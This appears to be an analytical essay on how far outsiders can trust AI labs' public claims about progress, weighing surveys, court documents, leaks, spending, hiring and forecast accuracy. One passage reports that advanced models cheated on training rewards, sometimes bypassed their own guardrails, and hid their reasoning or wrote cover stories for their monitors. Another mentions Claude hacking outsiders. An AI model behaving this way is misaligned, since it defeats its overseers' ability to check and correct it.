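Even the lower figure is three times the earlier pace, but it depends heavily on one model and on the dates Anthropic chose for its announcements. Counting from the older Opus 4.5 gives only 1.86 times the earlier pace. And Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview 19 days after it released Opus 4.6, so the two months between announcements don't measure how long the improvement took.

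The cause of the jump matters more for timelines than its exact size. If AI systems did much of the work, models were already helping to produce better models, and the next jump might come sooner. If the jump came from a discovery people made, another might not follow for a while.

Anthropic said that the gains it could identify came from human research rather than AI assistance. It had interviewed the people involved, but it withheld the details of the advance as sensitive and conceded that, of all its evidence, this was the hardest to substantiate publicly. The secrecy is understandable, because a lab would want to hide a real discovery from competitors. But Anthropic also had a reason to prefer this explanation, because its safety policy treats AI doubling the pace of progress as a serious warning sign.

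Some indirect evidence fits Anthropic's account. If AI had been speeding up all of the company's work, we might expect Opus 4.7 to have beaten the old trend too, but it didn't. That suggests a cause specific to Mythos Preview, such as a new method or a larger model, though AI assistance may also have come too late to help Opus 4.7. Outside analysts suspected that Anthropic had greatly increased the computing power it used for pretraining, but they had no reliable figures. In a survey, staff reported large productivity gains from using Mythos Preview, but this is evidence about work done with the model, not about how Anthropic built it.

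By September, Amodei was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. This differs from what Anthropic said in April but doesn't contradict it, because the cause could have changed in the meantime. METR's findings give some support to that possibility. According to Lorica, METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance explained about 80% of the acceleration by autumn 2026, while other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. This is consistent with Anthropic's account if the company's researchers made the crucial advances around late 2025, but the estimate is for a period rather than a particular model.

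An auditor could check the claim more directly without publishing any secrets. Experiment records would show when the main ideas first appeared, who proposed them and how much of the work AI systems did. Comparing training runs with and without the new method would show how much of the jump came from the method rather than from a larger model.

### Do insiders have many secrets?

There is a good case that labs don't know much that outsiders cannot see. Labs have a strong reason to release better models quickly, because withholding them means giving up revenue and risking the loss of customers to a competitor. Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they move between companies. Rivals tend to catch up, and Amodei wrote in November that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If one lab withholds a model, the public may soon learn what is possible from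 another lab's release.

Outsiders also learn about lab research through leaks. In late November, rumours spread that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Nolan reported that the company hadn't confirmed them and that some experts thought the claims were overblown or based on errors. According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), Anthropic published the research within about a day of the reports and said it had no real-world consequences. The rumours were right that there was a result, but they gave outsiders a poor idea of its importance.

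The release gaps partly support this view. Most are weeks or a few months long, so it is unlikely that any lab has been hiding a model years ahead of the others. But Mythos Preview shows that competition doesn't always force a general release, even when a company believes it has a much better model. Staff who change jobs mostly inform other labs, not the public. And if several labs paused releases at once, as Anthropic would like its competitors to do, outsiders could no longer rely on one company to reveal what another was hiding.

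Learning about a lab's progress a few months late matters little to someone who expects AGI in the 2040s, but a lot to someone judging a forecast for early 2027. It can also cause a forecasting error much longer than the delay itself if the hidden information is about the speed of progress. Suppose outsiders expect a milestone in 24 months, but insiders can see that progress has just doubled in speed and will stay at the new rate, so they expect it in 12. If outsiders learn of the change three months late, their estimate will have been a year too long for those three months.

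Reactions to METR's report suggest that this kind of information was still worth having. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report led many people to shorten their timelines, even though he thought its findings matched what OpenAI and Anthropic had already been saying.

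## Do people inside the labs believe what the labs say in public?

Outsiders who can't see a lab's evidence have to rely on its conclusions, which are worth much less if the people announcing them don't believe what they say. Leaders rarely reveal their private views directly, but there is some evidence of what people inside the labs believe from company staff polls, old emails released by courts, leaks, resignations, and purchasing and hiring decisions. Most of this evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. Much less has come out about private views at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, so the lack of embarrassing documents from those companies doesn't show that they are more candid.

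### Staff surveys

In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 US adults. One question listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when it would be technically possible for AI to do each as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it that way. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reported that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

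| Answer | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Share of own working time AI could cover by 2030 (average) | 75% | 28% of working time, among those with jobs |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of own current work by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |
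| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

The growth figures come from Anthropic's economic model, into which the researchers fed each person's answers.

The survey is evidence that Anthropic's leaders aren't telling outsiders a story that everyone at the company knows to be false. If they were, we wouldn't expect most staff to say in an internal poll that AI will soon be able to do most of their work. But the 91% figure doesn't show that staff share the company's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. The question allowed about three more years and set a much lower bar, because AI could make one Nobel-level discovery without surpassing Nobel winners in most fields. An employee who privately expected powerful AI in 2032 could still have said yes.

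Anthropic polled the two groups differently, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a detailed Korean summary by 박정환 (2026). For the public, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed members of an online panel and weighted their answers to match the adult population. Anthropic ran the staff poll itself and didn't weight the answers. Members of the public could also say they didn't know. Between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question, and the researchers left them out. If we count them as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery, the 39% falls to between 31% and 34%. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the original 39% had risen to 44%. These differences are small compared with the 52-point gap between the two groups.

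Low turnout probably doesn't explain the gap either. Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by late November, according to Nolan, so perhaps a quarter of them took part. Even if only 60% of the rest expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, about 68% of the whole company would expect one. Some employees may have given the answer they thought their employer wanted, especially if they doubted that the poll was anonymous. An outside pollster could test for that by asking former employees the same questions.

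The more serious problem is that staff could be sincere and wrong. They were optimistic enough about AI to join, and they usually own shares that will be worth far more if it transforms the economy, which makes it comfortable to believe that it will. They also hear the same arguments from the same people. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), reported that Amodei leads his staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks jokingly known as "Dario Vision Quests".

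Shared influences make a large survey much less informative about the future. If 1,334 people made independent errors, most of the errors would cancel out in the average. But suppose the correlation between any two employees' errors is 0.1. Their average would then be only about as reliable as the average of 10 independent people, according to the standard formula *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of people surveyed and *r* is the correlation. Polling more employees would hardly help, because at that correlation the equivalent number of independent people can never exceed 10. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it would be surprising if it were zero.

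On the other hand, staff have experience that the public lacks. *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) describes a research run at Anthropic that used 31 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, in about 36 hours. Parekh calculated that this was ten times what the most generous consumer subscription would allow in the same period, and nobody outside the company could use the model. Events since August also support the staff's view. In November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, produced with an unreleased version of Claude. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 now looks much more likely than most of the public thought in August.

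People at Anthropic don't all repeat the chief executive's message either. In June 2026 Amodei argued that significant, lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". A month later Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist who co-wrote the survey, wrote that "we don't see significant impact" on the US labour market so far, as Fortune (2026) reported. The two statements are compatible, since McCrory was describing the present and Amodei the future. But if Anthropic cared only about making its warnings sound urgent, it would have had a reason to stop McCrory from saying this publicly.

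### Documents and testimony

Private documents, unlike surveys, can show that someone believed one thing and said another. The best-known accusation against a lab leader came from OpenAI's own board, which dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, announcing that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". He returned within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

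The board gave no examples at the time, but Helen Toner, one of those directors, gave some in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. The ChatGPT complaint is weak evidence that he was hiding progress, because customers could already use similar models and OpenAI hadn't expected the launch to attract much attention. The complaint about safety processes matters more, because a chief executive who misinforms even the people who can dismiss him might well misinform the public.

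Bret Taylor, who chaired the board after Altman's return, answered Toner by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm had concluded that the directors dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development, or what OpenAI had told investors and customers. Altman apologised for how he had handled a dispute with one director. OpenAI released only a summary of the review. It explains why the directors acted but doesn't settle whether Altman had told them the truth about safety processes, and outsiders can't see what the lawyers found on that point.

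More evidence came from Musk v. OpenAI, a lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning their non-profit mission. Elon Musk, who brought the suit, co-founded OpenAI and now runs its competitor xAI. In October 2025 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its former chief scientist, testified about a memo he had written for the directors before they dismissed Altman, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever also conceded that much of what he knew was second-hand, mostly from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. His testimony is good evidence that he sincerely distrusted Altman, but much weaker evidence that Altman told any particular lie.

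An older email gives a clearer example of a lab's private plans differing from its public ones. When OpenAI introduced itself in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. Less than a month later, Sutskever wrote to Musk and the other leaders that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup."

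OpenAI published this email itself in March 2024, to show that Musk had known of the plan. It argued that the "open" in its name had always meant that everyone should benefit from AI, not that the company would share its methods. OpenAI eventually told the public, in its 2018 charter, that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. But for more than two years before that, a researcher deciding whether to join could have been misled on a point that OpenAI's leaders knew mattered to recruits.

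Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote private notes in 2017 that are harder to interpret. Musk's lawyers quoted passages in which Brockman worried that saying they were committed to the non-profit would turn out to be a lie if they adopted a for-profit structure three months later. OpenAI replied that the lawyers had taken the notes out of context, and that Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his own control. The notes show that Brockman was bothered by a gap he saw between what the founders might say and what they might do.

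The documents mostly suggest that the founders were sincere about the dangers of AI. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk they feared that giving him control of the company could lead to a dictatorship based on AGI. They had no product to promote, and by objecting they risked losing their main donor. An email that Altman sent Musk in May 2015 is weaker evidence. Altman wrote that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. He may well have believed this, but even in a private email he had a reason to be persuasive, because he was pitching a project to a rich man who was known to fear both AI and Google's lead in it.

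No court case has exposed Anthropic's internal records to the same degree, but the company has had to back away from an official account of its own risks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. One concerns a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that a misconfiguration, rather than "misaligned goals", was the best explanation for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic later backed away from that claim, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. This shows that the letter was too confident, but not whether anyone at Anthropic thought so when the company sent it. Staff messages about the incidents from before that date would help answer that question.

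### Leaks and resignations

An Axios report published on 24 November 2026 suggests that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are at least as worried as their leaders sound (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed that the most capable internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

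Parekh summarises the sources' two technical reasons. First, labs train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and receives a reward for passing tests. More capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by bypassing their own safety guardrails. Second, labs have relied on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a cover story for the people monitoring them.

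OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that a model isn't safe just because only company staff can use it, that the most difficult safety problems lay ahead, and that it might slow down even if doing so hurt the company. As Parekh reports their replies, neither company denied that employees were worried. Six days later, Anthropic disclosed a pause in general releases. The pause fits the Axios report, but Anthropic's stated reason was misuse by customers, a narrower concern than models deceiving their developers.

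The report is better evidence that the fears exist than of how common they are. "Many" could mean 50 people or 2,000, and two dozen sources are a tiny share of the two companies' staff. Alarmed people have more reason to talk to a journalist than others do. They may also want to influence events, and Parekh suggests that, without government action, insiders' public worries may be the next best way to slow the industry down. Still, people who leak to slow their employer down are unlikely to be helping it advertise. Some sources told Axios they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety and had lost touch with the risks.

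That last complaint shows why it can be misleading to ask what "the lab" believes. A chief executive, a safety researcher and a salesperson may hold three different views, and the company's public statements may match only one. Staff who write cheerful announcements and staff who fear the next model can both be sincere. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) reported in September that the labs were "in full panic" about the public's dislike of AI and unsure how to promote its benefits.

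Resignations are stronger evidence about individuals, because people who resign put their names to what they say and give up a well-paid job. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, a month after the staff survey, and accused it of being reckless by continuing to develop advanced AI. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to an October 2026 report in Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

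An Anthropic spokesperson gave Nolan the company's general answer to critics, which is that it wants to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that competitors have to match it on safety. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. This dispute is about Anthropic's conduct rather than its models' capabilities.

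Coxon didn't accuse Anthropic of inventing its progress. Someone who leaves a lab on bad terms has an obvious reason to expose faked results. If many people had left and none had made that accusation, this would be some evidence that the labs aren't faking their results, but only if people who leave are free to speak.

For years, many people who left OpenAI were not free to say publicly that they disagreed with it. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and the agreements also barred signers from revealing that the terms existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, thought he was giving up shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he hadn't known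 about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back earned shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and said that those who had signed were free to raise safety concerns.

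A calculation with invented numbers shows how much such terms can matter. Suppose that 20 people leave a lab knowing that it exaggerates its progress, and that each independently has a 20% chance of saying so publicly. The chance that all 20 stay silent is only about 1%, so silence would be strong evidence that there was nothing to report. If the threat of losing their shares cuts each person's chance of speaking to 2%, the chance that everyone stays silent rises to 67%, and silence is almost no evidence at all. The lack of complaints from people who left OpenAI before mid-2024 therefore shouldn't reassure anyone much. Confidentiality agreements, friendships and the wish to work in the industry again still discourage people from speaking, and legal protection for whistleblowers covers only some of what they might want to say.

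### Spending and hiring

A lab that expects powerful AI soon should plan for it, so outsiders can compare its plans with its forecasts. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying computing power more aggressively if it might soon have a "country of geniuses" in a data centre, Amodei's phrase for powerful AI. Ma (2026) reported his explanation in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*. Amodei thought such systems could arrive within one to two years, but he was less sure when they would bring in trillions of dollars. That might take another year or two, or possibly as many as five, though he was sceptical it would take that long.

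The delay matters because a company has to reserve data centres one to two years ahead. Anthropic's revenue was running at around $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually, so two more years at that rate would take it to $1 trillion. But Amodei said that if Anthropic committed to spending $1 trillion a year on computing and its revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. The same would happen if the growth came just a year later than expected.

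This reasoning holds even for a fairly confident company. Suppose a bold order for chips would leave a lab worth $3 trillion if revenue takes off on time and nothing if it takes off a year late, while a cautious order would leave it worth $2.5 trillion if on time and $1.5 trillion if late. The bold order has the higher expected value only if the lab thinks the chance of an on-time take-off is above 75%. With these invented numbers, a lab that orders cautiously could be 70% sure of its dates, but not 90% sure.

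Amodei's answer was therefore a good one, and it also showed more uncertainty than Anthropic's headline forecast a year earlier, which was late 2026 or early 2027. He asked Patel what would happen if the country of geniuses came in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027. He may have changed his mind since the forecast, or the question of bankruptcy may have made him think harder about the later dates.

Anthropic has since become bolder in its spending. In November 2025 it announced that it would spend $50 billion on US infrastructure. By October 2026, according to Calvin's list, it had made deals for $500 billion of computing power. This growth in spending is consistent with growing confidence in short timelines, but strong demand for today's models would also justify large orders.

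The same ambiguity affects the other labs. On OpenAI's October 2025 livestream, Altman put the company's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over the coming years, which makes sense if he believed AI would soon be able to do a lot of valuable work. But OpenAI's investors and suppliers carry much of the risk, so its leaders can bet more boldly than they would with their own money. Amodei accused some competitors, without naming them, of "just doing stuff because it sounds cool". Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, was planning to spend up to $185 billion on capital projects in 2026, and Meta up to $135 billion. Both could use the new data centres for search, advertising or other services if AGI didn't arrive.

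Hiring provides more detailed evidence. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. Hiring managers were also putting more weight on independence and judgment, and less on technical expertise. By August 2026, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) gives further figures from the study. Entry-level jobs fell from 27% to 9% of technical hiring, and about a third of machine learning managers said they were hiring fewer people because of AI.

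Junior hiring is a useful test of whether managers believe their company's forecasts, because companies hire juniors partly for what they will be able to do in a few years. Suppose a new graduate takes two years to become fully productive. A manager who expects AI to do that work within two years has little reason to hire the graduate. The fall in junior hiring is therefore what we would expect if Anthropic's managers believed its forecasts. But they could also be hiring fewer juniors because Claude already writes routine code, or because a famous company can attract as many experienced engineers as it wants. It would be more revealing to know whether Anthropic has cut junior hiring for work that AI can't do yet but that the company expects it to do soon.

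The company's overall headcount kept growing while more than half of its staff thought AI could take over most of their work by 2030. That growth can be consistent with the company's forecasts, because the study also found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. While that lasts, running more agents requires more people to direct and check them. A lab also has good reason to hire someone who will be useful for only the next 18 months if it thinks that period will decide who leads the industry.

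Anthropic's critics are more concerned with whether it acts on what its leaders say about danger. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI, charges that it does not. One might expect people who thought their own product might kill everyone to stop building it or devote themselves to getting everyone to stop. Calvin makes a similar case in detail, with a list that includes the $500 billion in deals, an in-house chip team, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic also rewrote its safety policy and dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control.

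Amodei replied to Calvin that the business decisions were ordinary and predated his September call to slow frontier AI development, and he defended the new safety policy as necessary for flexibility. He also listed actions that had lost Anthropic money or political favour over the past year. It had supported SB 53, a California law on AI safety, when regulation was unpopular, delayed Mythos, refused to sell to companies based in China, and put strong filters on its models to prevent their use for biological weapons. Mowshowitz, who is often harsh about Anthropic, agreed that the company had given up a lot by taking these actions, though he thought that other considerations had left it no choice in several cases.

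The best reply to Soares, which doesn't depend on that list, is that someone who fears AI would still build it quickly if they shared Amodei's beliefs. He believes that other companies will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does, and that a safety-minded company has far more influence over the rest if it is at the frontier. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous critique, CA23 (2026) infers a more specific plan from the company's conduct, which is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use up its lead on safety research before going further. CA23 considers this plan deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month, but Anthropic could still sincerely believe in it.

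This reply defends Anthropic against the charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't show that the company's leaders are sincere, because a company that cared only about profit would also build quickly. Better evidence comes from cases where fear of AI and the desire for profit would lead to different decisions. Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos from general release, as a frightened company would. But it also dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally, a promise that could have become very expensive. A company would do that if it cared mainly about competing, or if it had come to think that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

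Leaders' personal finances could provide another test of whether they believe their public claims. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so US law requires its directors and senior executives to report when they buy or sell them. Executives who expect their company to have a country of geniuses running within a year or two should be reluctant to sell, unless they want to spread their risk or give the money away.

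## How accurate have lab leaders' forecasts been?

Lab leaders can sincerely believe their forecasts and still be poor forecasters. Their accuracy is hard to measure because few of them make forecasts specific enough to judge right or wrong.

### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires its exact wording, its deadline, the forecaster's probability, and an observation that will settle it. Lab leaders usually omit the probability and say "may" or "probably" instead, and people understand such words very differently. In 1951 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had meant when they agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

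The usual measure of a probability forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Scorers average the results over many forecasts, and anyone who averages above 0.25 would have done better by saying 50% every time.

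The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards candour. If a chief executive privately thinks a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving on time, saying 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, while saying 90% to impress investors gives 0.33. Executives get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. This encourages candour only if someone scores the forecasts and the executive cares about the result.

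One miss is weak evidence against a forecaster who said 50%, because even a perfect forecaster will miss about half of such forecasts. Redwood Research makes this point about Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, an outcome Redwood gave a 6% chance. Suppose we start out thinking that 50% and 6% are equally likely to be the right figure. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, our confidence in the lower figure should rise only modestly, to about 65%. If it does arrive, we should be about 89% confident in the higher figure. A run of misses is stronger evidence, because a forecaster whose 50% forecasts are sound has only a 3% chance of missing five in a row if the events are independent.

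### Twelve forecasts

The forecasts below come from the leaders' own essays, posts and recorded remarks. Altman's are from his essays *Moore's Law for Everything*, *The Intelligence Age* and *The Gentle Singularity*. Amodei's are from a public interview transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Musk gave one of his to the New York Times and posted the other on X. Hassabis gave his on the Big Technology podcast and at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave his on Joe Rogan's podcast. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, gave his in answer to a questionnaire on the online forum LessWrong.

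| Speaker and source | Forecast | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, LessWrong, June 2011 | Human-level AI: 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | 2018, 2028 and 2050 | Open |
| Musk, New York Times, July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years | July 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, *Moore's Law for Everything*, March 2021 | Within five years, programs will read legal documents and give medical advice | March 2026 | True, about three years early |
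| Altman, same essay | AI will make new scientific discoveries in the decades after the next one | After 2031 | Happened sooner |
| Musk, X, March 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human next year | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, *The Intelligence Age*, September 2024 | Superintelligence "possible" in "a few thousand days" | None | Too vague to score |
| Zuckerberg, Joe Rogan's podcast, January 2025 | "Probably in 2025", AI that can do the work of a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Probably some months late |
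| Hassabis, Davos, January 2025 | AI-designed drugs "hopefully" in clinical trials by the end of the year | End of 2025 | Missed; he later said the end of 2026 |
| Hassabis, Big Technology podcast, January 2025 | AGI "probably a handful of years away" | None | Too vague to score |
| Amodei, Council on Foreign Relations, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Came true late, at Anthropic |
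| Amodei, same interview | Anthropic's models "may" reach its third safety level this year | End of 2025 | True in May 2025, with Anthropic as judge |
| Altman, *The Gentle Singularity*, June 2025 | 2026 will "likely" bring systems that can work out novel insights | End of 2026 | True |

If "probably" and "likely" both mean about 70%, Musk's 2024 forecast scores 0.49 and Altman's of June 2025 scores 0.09. Several of these results depend on how strictly one reads the wording. In 2025 AI models reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad's problems, so they were already better than nearly everyone at some difficult tasks. But they were also failing at ordinary office work, so Musk's forecast was wrong under any normal understanding of "smarter".

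Zuckerberg's forecast is closer. The best evidence comes from another company, Anthropic, which reported that its coding agent's success rate on the most open-ended engineering tasks, as judged by another Claude model, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. So in late 2025 the agent succeeded on only about a quarter of these tasks, less than most managers would expect from a mid-level engineer.

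Anthropic's third safety level applies to models that could help an unskilled person do dangerous biological or chemical work that would otherwise take something like a PhD. Amodei's forecast about this level was correct, but his own company decided when it had been reached. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted the level's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

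Lab leaders have also underestimated AI progress. In a 2021 essay, Altman predicted that AI would do assembly-line work within a decade and make scientific discoveries only after that. The order was wrong. By late 2026 AI had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, while robots were still a small presence on most assembly lines. Meta's Yann LeCun made a clearer mistake, which can't have come from a wish to please investors. In January 2022 he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained only on text, even "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Language models were answering that question correctly within about a year.

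In January 2025, Altman wrote in a blog post, *Reflections*, that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". This is his best-known statement about AGI, but it isn't in the table because it gives no date and so isn't really a forecast. OpenAI's charter gives one traditional definition of AGI: highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. On that definition, his claim would be false if building AGI turned out to need a major idea that OpenAI didn't have in January 2025. Outsiders would struggle to establish this even after AGI was built, because labs keep their methods secret and could disagree about what counts as a major idea.

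In the same post he did give a date, writing that in 2025 the first AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change companies' output. Coding agents did spread quickly that year. It is much less clear that they materially changed companies' output, and because he wrote "may", the forecast is compatible with either result.

Altman was apparently more specific in private. Axios cites a New York Times report that he told Donald Trump, shortly before the inauguration, that the industry would deliver AGI during Trump's term, which ends in late January 2029. Anthropic made much the same promise about powerful AI in its March 2025 letter to the White House. Altman and Anthropic may both have believed it, but a president has more reason to act on something he expects to happen while he is in office.

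Amodei also gave a more cautious forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations four days after that letter. He said it would take another two or three years, "maybe four", to reach models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields, and put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent". His range of dates begins in March 2027, roughly where Anthropic's "late 2026 or early 2027" ends. The letter's web announcement gave the earlier dates without a probability.

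### Did AI write 90% of the code?

Amodei made his forecast about code at the same event, in answer to a question about jobs. He described a world in which AI writes 90% of the code and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He switched from "I think" to "may", which suggests that he was less sure of the second forecast. He also said that programmers would still have to decide what to build and how it should fit together, so he wasn't predicting that most of them would soon be out of work.

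He didn't say whose code he meant. The question was about jobs across the economy, so the natural reading is all the code that people are paid to write. Redwood Research chose to read it as a claim about Anthropic's own code, which gave the forecast a better chance of being right. "Writing" is ambiguous too. It could mean only the lines that engineers merge into the company's permanent codebase, or also include scripts that someone runs once and throws away.

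| Reading | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's code, counting what goes into products | 20–25%, by a chatbot's estimate | No reliable figure |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50% | Over 90% |
| All useful code written at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% | Presumably higher still |

The estimate of AI's share of everyone's code is weak. The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the forecast. Citing industry surveys, Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. Nobody has measured all the world's code, but the true figure would have to be several times higher for the forecast to be right. The head of one AI start-up told The Information that he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90% of front-end code, the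 part of a website or app that users see.

The figures for Anthropic in autumn 2025 come from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published about seven months after the forecast. Redwood relied on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. It concluded that AI wrote about 90% of merged code on a minority of teams, but that the company average was "more like 50%". Anthropic hadn't published a precise figure that could confirm or refute this outside estimate.

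By then Amodei had already said his forecast had come true. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. The following month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. Several articles, including MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, reported the stronger claim.

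Redwood was more troubled by this than by the missed forecast. Amodei had corrected himself within moments, but only when asked, and he didn't correct the headlines that followed. Redwood thought he probably had only a vague sense of the number, which is plausible, since someone who says "70, 80, 90%" doesn't seem to have an exact figure in mind. That would clear him of lying, but "absolutely true" still wouldn't be a candid answer, because someone unsure whether the figure is 70% or 90% doesn't know that a forecast of 90% has come true. He also had reason to round up, because the claim made both his forecasting and his company's progress look better.

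To work out how wrong the forecast was, Redwood assumed that Amodei's central guess was the middle of his range, about four and a half months. That implies a probability of around 65% that it would happen within six months. If the forecast is read as being about Anthropic's merged code, its Brier score is 0.42, which is worse than saying 50% but not disastrous. Redwood estimated that its own, more sceptical expectations would have beaten Amodei's by "a little over 1 bit". A one-bit advantage means giving the actual outcome twice the probability that the other side gave it. For example, someone who saw a 20% chance of reaching 90% by September gave the actual outcome 80%, while Amodei gave it 35%. The ratio is about 2.3, or 1.2 bits.

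The evidence changed quickly in 2026, although Anthropic's measures changed too. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, announced in January that AI had written all of his code for over two months. At about the same time, Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* reported that 70–90% of code across the company's teams was "being written with Claude Code assistance". That is a looser standard, because an engineer who accepts only a few suggestions has also had assistance.

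In June Anthropic finally gave a figure for merged code, reporting that Claude had written more than 80% of it in May. On 2 November it filed an amended prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The prospectus stated that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Redwood had asked a year earlier for a number in a more credible document than an interview, and the prospectus meets that request.

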